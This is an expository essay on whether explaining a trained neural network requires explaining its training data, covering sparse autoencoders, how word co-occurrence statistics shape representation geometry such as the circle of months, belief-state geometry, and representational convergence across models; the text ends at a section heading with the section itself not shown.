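# Explaining a trained network and explaining its training data

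## The network, its data, and the claim that they must be explained together

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program fits a collection of examples. Most of what a trained network can do with photographs or sentences therefore comes from the examples. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, mostly look at the network, while people who document and audit datasets mostly look at the examples. These may not be separate jobs. Chris Olah (2015), in *Visualizing Representations*, took the strong position that anyone who understands a network must understand its data too.

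### From examples to weights

A network that reads handwritten digits can take a small greyscale image as a list of 784 brightness values and output a probability for each of the ten digits. It computes this output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. If the layer has a hundred units, the activation has a hundred numbers, so each image becomes a point in a hundred-dimensional activation space. A language model does the same with text, taking a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and outputting a probability for every possible next token.

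Training needs a score, the loss. In the notation of Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, with weights w and n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, the loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A network that is always certain and always right scores zero. One that spreads its bets evenly over ten digits scores log 10, about 2.3. Training works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss on a handful of examples, makes all those changes, and repeats.

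The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and answers occur in the source of the examples. A dataset is a sample from this distribution, so a low loss on the dataset does not guarantee a low loss on the whole distribution. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, deliberately chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant.

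### Representations and features

Olah's simplest example is a dataset of two curves on a plane, placed so that no straight line separates them. A network without middle layers can only draw a straight line, so it can't separate the curves. A network with a middle layer bends the plane so that a straight line can separate them. The bent version of the data is that layer's representation, meaning the way the layer arranges a set of inputs as points in its activation space. An arrangement requires many inputs, while a single input has only an activation, so the definition of a representation already involves data.

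A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that pushing an activation along the direction should change the network's behaviour in a way that matches the feature. They also list counterexamples to the idea that features are always directions. Single units are usually a poor place to look for features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

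The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network for pulling such features apart. What goes in is one activation h, a list of d numbers. An encoder turns it into a longer list z, perhaps four or eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction from a learned dictionary, adds up the results, and so produces an approximate copy of h. Training minimises the average of

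‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the decoder. The left-hand term punishes a bad copy, the right-hand term punishes the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

SAEs are trained to be sparse because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many ways of writing h as a sum, most of them meaningless. The method assumes that any one input has only a few of the many properties a network can represent, so the directions in a short sum are more likely to correspond to those properties. Penalizing the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training couldn't use it to adjust the entries. Designers also fix every dictionary direction at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions, without making the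 SAE any sparser.

The average in that formula is over activations from a large corpus, so someone has to choose the corpus before the SAE can learn any features.

### What there is to explain

People who say they have explained a network may mean that they can list its features. They may mean that they know its algorithm, the steps by which earlier features produce later ones and finally the output. Or they may mean that they can predict what it will do on new inputs, which is what a regulator or a user tends to care about. Someone can have a long list of features without knowing the algorithm, and a tester who runs thousands of inputs through the network can often predict the next output without examining its internals. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that even good work on algorithms mostly describes what a model computes without addressing why training produced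 that computation.

A dataset can also be explained in several ways. For the digits, one could describe the images and labels themselves, their statistics (how often sevens occur, which pixels tend to be dark together), or the process that produced them, including the people who wrote the digits, the schools that taught them to write, and whoever scanned and labelled the pages. *Model Science* (2025) arranges the world, data and model as a triad. People gather data to understand something in the world, build a model from the data, and then test the model against the world. Data science concentrates on the data, while the proposed "model science" is the study of one fixed model, which may even involve creating artificial data to test it.

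Even for a linear model, explaining the model and explaining the data can give different answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then used two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The interventional version varies each input independently of the others. For a linear model, the credit of input i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average, so body mass index, which has no coefficient, gets zero. The observational version takes account of correlations in the data, and it gives body mass index credit because body mass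 index carries information about the inputs the model uses.

Both versions have legitimate uses. In a lending example, Chen and colleagues let applicants reset the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, and their predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a leukaemia dataset, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, while a biologist uses the model only to learn about the genes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the distinction, comparing both versions in a fairness test on US census data.

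In the mortality model, a larger waist and higher blood pressure each lower the predicted risk of death. The coefficients give a correct and complete account of what the model does with those inputs. But why fitting produced such an odd result can't be explained from the coefficients alone, because it depends on who was in the survey and how the inputs are correlated.

### Olah's thesis

The essay consists largely of plots of representations, and Olah, then an intern with Google's deep learning research group, noticed that they showed the data at least as much as the network. The essay therefore compares a network to a telescope, which transforms the sky into something people can see. One learns a little about the telescope by watching how it magnifies, but what one learns about the stars is more remarkable. People stop noticing a good telescope until they see a scratch on the lens. On this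 view, most of what people learn about networks from representations comes from similar surprises or from comparing one representation with another.

Olah argues in a footnote that the network is a function whose domain is the data manifold, the thin region of input space that real examples occupy. Nearly every possible setting of 784 pixels is noise, and very few look like a digit. Olah concludes from this that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on." Taken literally, the footnote is wrong, since the network also returns an answer for noise. It makes better sense as a claim about where the network's behaviour is meaningful, but that leaves out the inputs that worry people most, the ones unlike anything in training.

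In another footnote, Olah uses the thesis to argue against people who ask for simpler models. A support vector machine is an older classification method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Olah says people understand support vector machines but not visual recognition. If support vector machines could solve visual recognition, people would understand it. So support vector machines cannot solve it, and neither can any other model that people really understand. Olah adds that this is not a proof, but means it seriously.

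The weak point is the word "understand", because it refers only to the method. People could know every line of the method without knowing what one particular machine, fitted to a million photographs, had learned to rely on. The same is true of neural networks. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that everyone in the field understands the fewer than 100 lines of code that define and train an image classifier, but the millions of resulting weights are opaque to the same people.

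Yet Lillicrap and Kording reach a position close to Olah's, through an argument about compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. Visual recognition is even harder to describe briefly, because it depends on many facts that can't be derived from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. A network has to store such facts to use them. If the data have no short description, a model that does well on them won't have one either. This argument is better than the one in the footnote, but it applies only to short explanations. A very long explanation may still be useful, and SAEs have since produced dictionaries of millions of features, many of which can be interpreted individually.

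### Four claims in one

Olah's thesis runs together several things that could be true or false separately.

- (a) The statistics of the data shape the network's representations.
- (b) Nobody can read a representation without data.
- (c) Understanding the model requires understanding the data.
- (d) Understanding the data is enough to understand the model.

Olah asserts (c) and relies on (a) and (b). Nobody in this literature explicitly defends (d), but people tacitly assume it whenever they inspect a training set and say how the model will behave.

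Claim (a) is the easiest to test, because one can change the data and look at the resulting representations. Olah remarks that word representations learned from news differ from those learned from Wikipedia. The claim allows for other influences. In Olah's plots, for example, the type of unit in a layer leaves a recognisable geometric pattern.

Claim (b) is nearly true by definition if a representation is an arrangement of inputs. It has more content as a claim about networks in general, but there *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) offers a rival approach, which looks for algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. If researchers can interpret a representation only through data, as the claim implies, some of the structure they find may belong to the inputs and provide little evidence of how the network processes them. Biderman and colleagues list telling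 these apart as an open problem.

The clearest opposition to (c) comes from physics. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as a property of a model's form, independent of data and of knowledge about the subject. On this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether its constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1. Connecting the model to knowledge of the world is a separate, later step, which they call explainability. This works well for Newton's law, because physicists chose the form and the law's content is in its form. But the same neural network architecture can learn digits or faces, and the two resulting networks differ only in the values of their weights, which the definition leaves out. Still, the separation is sometimes real, as in the mortality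 model. How much understanding of the data (c) requires probably depends on whether we are asking what the model computes or why it computes it.

Claim (d) does not follow from the others. Together they make the data a cause of the network and a necessary part of any explanation of it, but not a sufficient explanation. Wang and Murfet give a small case in which (d) fails. They trained networks to classify strings of brackets, using training data on which two rules both score perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The string ")(" passes the second check but fails the first. Some of the trained networks follow one rule and some the other. A person who understood the dataset completely would know that both rules fit, but would still have to examine a particular network to learn which one it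 follows.

A defender of (d) could reply by adding the rest of the training recipe: the architecture, the order of the examples, and the random starting weights. In principle, the full recipe fixes the outcome, so running it again would produce the same network. But that would only give us a second copy of the network we were trying to explain. Lillicrap and Kording complained that people who have both the recipe and the weights cannot say how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

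### From data through structure to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) quotes Olah's sentence at the start of its discussion of internal structure and builds an argument about AI alignment on it. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants. Developers pursue it mainly by fine-tuning on chosen examples and by training on people's preferences between outputs. The paper argues that all such methods work by changing the data that the model in effect learns from. On this account, developers never set the model's internal structure directly; the data shape it, and it determines how the model generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs outside the training set.

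This would be harmless if the data determined the structure, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that they often do not, because of underspecification: different solutions can fit the training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere. Passing every test on familiar data therefore does not show which solution a model has found. Their argument needs (a) and (c), and it is urgent because (d) fails.

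They go further and argue that even data which single out the right behaviour may not be enough. The reasoning comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Compare a simple solution U, which is slightly wrong, with a complex solution V, which is right. Each has a loss ℓ and a local learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity that is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. After n examples the log-odds in favour of U are approximately

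n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n.

The left-hand term counts against U and grows in proportion to n, while the right-hand term favours U and grows only in proportion to log n. V therefore overtakes U eventually, but this can take many examples. If U's loss is higher by 0.01 per example and its coefficient is lower by 10, U stays ahead until about 9,100 examples. If U is a shortcut that only resembles what the developers intended, a training run that stops too early will produce the shortcut.

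The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that actual training works differently. They point to an experiment in which small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, moved first towards a simpler solution and then to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from a toy problem and doesn't establish whether the same trade-off governs large language models.

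They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has been enough so far and may continue to be. They reply that tinkering produced the steam engine, but accidents multiplied as pressures and temperatures rose, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The second is that the links from data to structure to behaviour may be too complicated for anyone to understand. They cite the readable features that SAEs have found, but concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may still be out of reach. Their programme involves both reading a network's structure, through interpretability, and writing it, by choosing data to produce a desired structure, which they call patterning. Both become harder under reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. The model's behaviour then helps generate its training data, so there is no finished dataset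 to explain before training begins.

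## How statistics of the data set the geometry of representations

With a finished dataset, the best support for claim (a), that data statistics shape representations, would be to predict a representation's shape from the text alone and then find that shape in the network. This is now possible for some families of words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives that the months should lie on a circle, based on how often their names occur near each other on Wikipedia. The proofs cover only the simplest language models and the simplest statistics of text, but the same circle appears in large language models.

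### From counts to coordinates

The counting takes one pass through the corpus, here 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For each occurrence of a word, Karkada and colleagues recorded every word within 16 places of it, with a weight of 16 for immediate neighbours, falling to 1 for words 16 places away. Dividing by the total weight gives P_ij, the probability that words i and j co-occur. P_i is the probability of word i on its own. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j, so the interesting part is the departure from that product:

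M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The normalised co-occurrence matrix has a row and a column for each of the 25,000 most common words. An entry is zero if its two words co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive if they co-occur more often.

M is close to an older measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). For two words that co-occur at twice the chance rate, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. The measures differ more for extreme pairs. At ten times the chance rate, M is 1.64 and PMI is 2.30, and for a pair that never co-occurs, M is −2 and PMI is minus infinity. M is much easier to work with because minimising squared errors on PMI gives too much weight to pairs that hardly ever co-occur.

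A word embedding represents a word by the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs. The dot product of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The program word2vec, from 2013, learns embeddings by adjusting them until words that occur together have large dot products and random pairs have small ones. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, with enough dimensions, the best possible dot products are the PMI values. But real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can only hold a compressed version of the matrix of PMI values, and for a decade nobody knew which compressed version they held.

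Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its loss with the first few terms of a Taylor series and chose weights that put all pairs of words on an equal footing. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where row i of W is the embedding of word i. Training therefore looks for the embeddings whose dot products best reproduce M.

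The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern, with one number for each word, that multiplication by M rescales but does not otherwise change. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. M is the sum of all these patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue, and the best embedding with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The coordinate of word i on axis μ is

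W_iμ = Φ_iμ √λ_μ,

where Φ_iμ is the word's entry in the μ-th eigenvector and λ_μ is the eigenvalue. The square root is there because a dot product multiplies two coordinates, which restores the whole eigenvalue.

The network also learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. This part of the mathematics is older than its application to text. In papers from 2014 and 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training dynamics of deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that the extra layers dramatically change the course of learning, even though such a network can only compute what a single layer could. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the exact solutions for two layers required a squared-error loss, uncorrelated inputs and very small starting weights. The word2vec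 result requires no such assumption about the data, so it can apply to real text.

The eigenvector formula describes an approximation of word2vec. To check the approximation, Karkada and colleagues trained the approximate model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared it with real word2vec. The two closely matched in what they learned, the order in which they learned it, and their performance on standard tests. The later papers rely on this match. They usually compute embeddings directly from the eigenvectors instead of training word2vec, so their experiments on "word embeddings" test assumptions about the text and do not retest the formula.

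### Why the months form a circle

How often two months co-occur on Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends to a good approximation only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. The association also declines roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

A matrix with this symmetry stays the same when every month is moved forward by one place, so shifting an eigenvector in this way gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Sine and cosine waves around the calendar have this property, because a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. The sine and cosine share an eigenvalue, so their axes have equal length, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

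Four seasons are enough to see the whole calculation. Let the entry of M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for adjacent seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The eigenvalues are:

- 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2, for the pattern that is the same for every season;
- 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, twice, for the cosine and sine that go round once a year;
- 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, for the pattern that alternates between plus and minus.

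With n words, a paired wave has radius √(2λ/n), and an unpaired pattern has size √(λ/n). The circle therefore has radius √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the alternating ripple has size √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

| Season | Shared part | Cosine | Sine | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

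The dot products match the numbers we started with. For winter and spring, the shared part contributes 0.55, the circle 0 and the ripple −0.05, which adds up to 0.5. For winter and summer, the sum is 0.55 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.2. Subtracting the average season, as people normally do before plotting, removes the shared part. This leaves a saddle shaped like a Pringle crisp, a circle whose rim goes up at winter and summer and down at spring and autumn. The twelve months form the same shape. An embedding with too few dimensions loses the ripple before the circle.

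The circle has a larger eigenvalue than the alternating pattern because co-occurrence declines with distance, which is a fact about how people write about the calendar. Symmetry alone does not guarantee this order. If we swap the numbers, so that adjacent seasons have 0.2 and opposite ones 0.5, the alternating pattern has eigenvalue 1.1 and the circle only 0.5. The main division would then be between winter and summer on one side and spring and autumn on the other.

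In 2019, Saxe and colleagues saw this kind of circle in a linear network they trained on artificial periodic data. The 2026 paper traces such a circle to ordinary text.

### Years, dates and maps

Years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020, the ends of the range that Karkada and colleagues plotted, are not joined. The eigenvectors are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and the years lie along an open, rippling curve. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous figure, the looping curve that an oscilloscope draws from two sine waves. The Wikipedia embeddings give these figures, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they are not interchangeable with their neighbours, which breaks the symmetry and bends the curve.

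The waves also explain a finding about language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had shown that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates, can recover the date of an event or the latitude and longitude of a place. A probe can recover a straight timeline from a curve that bends back on itself because a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and each further wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/r for r components on a line and to 1/√r on a map, so halving it takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. They confirmed the predicted decline on embeddings of the years from 1900 onwards, fitting probes to 60 years at a time. A probe that recovers dates is therefore weak evidence that a model has special machinery for time, since simple co-occurrence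 would make the probe work anyway.

For the comparison with a real language model, Karkada and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for months formed a circle, and those for years formed a rippled curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components varied slowly across the map, much as they did in a model that used only the distances between states.

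Some of the mismatches come from the network. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. One large component for the states only separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle of months because it is also a verb, and the researchers excluded it when they fitted the axes. Gemma also places May away from the circle when given the word alone, but when given the prompt it moves May towards the circle over successive layers, which a theory with one fixed list of numbers per word can't describe.

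The theory also correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simple version of the proof assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the actual matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

No one has proved that the result must hold for transformers. Karkada and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, suggest that language models learn the statistics of pairs first and build more complicated knowledge on top. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, correlates strongly with co-occurrence when averaged over a corpus. That would help explain why pair counts account for so much of the geometry in a network that could use much more information.

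### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months from the data and the circle remained, so it does not require them.

Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the matrix instead of the text. They set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made the whole 12-by-12 block of M zero, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased co-occurrence values. Deleting the sentences would be a somewhat harsher test, because removing a sentence about skiing from December to March also removes a link between each month and skiing. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues deleted sentences to test analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and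 the analogies still held.

The circle remains because many other words vary in frequency with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". To check this, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from a matrix of just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month-month entries set to zero. The months came out in order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

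The mathematical reason is that the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the months always fill only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, changing those entries hardly moves the leading eigenvectors. The embedding's low dimension also matters, since in the idealised theory an embedding with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the zeros exactly. Compression keeps the widely shared pattern and drops the local exception.

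This makes it harder to say which part of the data is responsible for the geometry, because no particular set of sentences about months is necessary for the circle. Keeping the order of the months out of a model would also require changing the text about seasonal topics such as ski resorts and hurricanes.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument from the calendar's one kind of symmetry to any symmetry that forms a group, which is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as shifts, reflections or rotations. If the moves leave the co-occurrence matrix of a family of words unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations. This algebraic term is unrelated to a layer's representation and means the smallest sets of patterns that the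 moves mix only among themselves. For shifts around a circle, these are the sine and cosine pairs. The group determines which patterns are possible, and their sizes depend on the text.

Storan and colleagues' first new case is music. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. Transposition moves them all up or down, and inversion turns the scale upside down and exchanges major with minor. The researchers counted which chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. A table of these counts has 300 independent entries, but only 19 if transposition and inversion leave it unchanged. Those 19 numbers captured 82% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

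The main plane of the resulting embedding is the circle of fifths, a diagram in which neighbouring keys are seven semitones apart. The leading wave goes round five times per octave, whereas for the months it was the slowest wave. This places chords a semitone apart 150 degrees from each other and chords a fifth apart only 30 degrees from each other. Bach's harmony moves by fifths more often than by semitones, so the faster wave has the larger eigenvalue. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, but in that case the authors estimated the statistics from the network's own activations.

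The second case is the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and asked where this arrangement came from. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. The simplest three are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and harmonics that vary more rapidly should follow. Storan and colleagues found the predicted sequence in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the simplest harmonics matched the true positions with a cosine of 0.92.

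The link to text is weaker here. Storan and colleagues could not count co-occurrences in Mistral's training data, so they looked for the same structure in books. They chose four stargazing guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in those four tracked positions in the sky. The match was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. They estimated from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text of that kind would reach Mistral's level. Suitable text therefore exists, and a large model may well have been trained on enough of it. But because they chose the guides for showing this structure, the result is not a fully independent test. In text8, a general Wikipedia sample 130 times the size of the four guides, the correlation was practically zero.

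Storan and colleagues also say that many families of words will have no such symmetry. The theorem explains little about the vocabulary of a contract or an argument.

### How often is often enough?

M divides out word frequency, so it describes the shape that the statistics tend to produce, but not how much text a network needs before that shape appears. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied that question for facts, such as which instrument a musician plays.

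Researchers tested whether a single linear map can replace the model's own computation. The map takes the activation for a subject, such as Miles Davis, and approximates the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". They fitted one map for each relation, such as the instrument a musician plays, from eight examples, then used the map to edit activations. If the map is good, editing the activation for Miles Davis can make the model answer "guitar". The causality score is the share of these edits that work.

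Merullo and colleagues then counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation occurred together in the training text, searching about two trillion tokens for the OLMo models. The correlation between this count and the causality score was 0.82, higher than for counts of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). A good linear map appeared consistently once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

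The evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not train models on texts that differed only in these counts, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes formed below the threshold. A model can also learn facts without representing them linearly, so a missing linear representation does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when it had a few examples in the prompt, but only 44% of the edits worked.

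### Structure that no pair of words shows

All the derivations so far use statistics of pairs, but text can have structure that doesn't appear in pairs. An example is text made of three-bit groups, in which the first two bits are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Any two of the bits are independent, so a table of co-occurrences shows only chance frequencies, even though the first two bits in each group determine the third.

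Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on this process and on others like it. Each process is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the state but can keep a probability for each one. If η is the current list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chances of each move together with the token x, then seeing x changes the list to

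η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to one. Each such list is a belief state. With three hidden states it is a point in a triangle, whose corners stand for certainty. Plotting the belief states after every possible sequence gives a shape that depends on the process alone, and for one process with three states and three tokens the shape is a fractal.

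Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of that process. They used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-dimensional residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. They found the fractal, which emerged gradually over training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the plot collapsed to a point. This rules out the worry that regression could produce any shape given enough dimensions.

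For the process with the two random bits, Shai and colleagues found the belief states in the joined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the represented states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had different representations for histories that lead to the same next-token prediction but to different predictions later.

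So data can determine geometry in ways that pair counts don't capture at all. But explaining geometry this way requires knowing the process that generated the data. Shai and colleagues used machines with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, and Shai and colleagues expect there would be too many to fit in the residual stream without compression.

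Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly, but its belief states are not laid out linearly. The data therefore do not require the linear arrangement, though training tends to find it.

### Geometry and use

Representations of categories show how easy it is to read too much into geometry. Kiho Park and colleagues found that language models represent "bird" roughly as the direction for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. They gave a functional explanation, that this arrangement lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting the "animal" part.

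Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtained nearly the same right angles without any network. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of general and specific terms, and found that co-occurrence declines roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix with this pattern split the tree from coarse to fine, first separating plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same splits appear in word embeddings and in the output vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next word. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." Their evidence does not establish the second half of that claim, because they show that co-occurrence is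 enough to produce the pattern in word embeddings, but a language model could have more than one reason to arrange its words this way.

Shai and colleagues say that the belief states suggest a network that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, but that they did not test whether it does. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did test whether models use the circles for days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for calendar arithmetic. Earlier, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found that GPT-2 represents the numbers from 0 to 100 along a U-shaped curve, but did not use the curve for the task they studied.

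## Whether the same data always produce the same network

If word counts can determine where the months lie, the dataset might determine everything else about a network too. James Betker (2023) argued for this view in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker had noticed that very different designs converged to the same point if they had the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time. For example, large image generators with different architectures produced the same images. Betker concluded that architecture and training settings only affect how efficiently a model reaches that point, and that the dataset alone determines the model's behaviour, so the name "ChatGPT" refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

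The post is short and gives no measurements, so it rests on Betker's experience. It also concerns what models produce on inputs like those they were trained on. Two networks could give matching outputs on such inputs and still work differently inside, or behave differently on unusual ones.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collected evidence that networks also resemble each other internally. The first layers of many vision networks contain similar filters that respond to edges at particular angles, and animal visual systems have such filters too. Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple learned map to connect the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another. The combined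 network still performed well, even when one of the original networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, and the other from photographs of places.

That result fits poorly with Betker's view. If two datasets produce interchangeable layers, the common structure must come from something the datasets share. Huh and colleagues think it comes from the world. They hypothesize that networks' representations converge on one statistical model of reality as the networks grow and learn more tasks, even if some are trained only on images and others only on text.

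Huh and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, so pictures co-occur as often as the matching descriptions do. For a network that learns from co-occurrences much as word2vec does, the best dot products are again the PMI values, up to a constant, so they are the same for pictures and descriptions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match up in this way. Some things that can be described, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph.

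For real networks, Huh and colleagues used a score based on nearest neighbours, which they measured on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many items were on both lists. The score is the average share in common, from 0 to 1. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

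### Later tests of convergence

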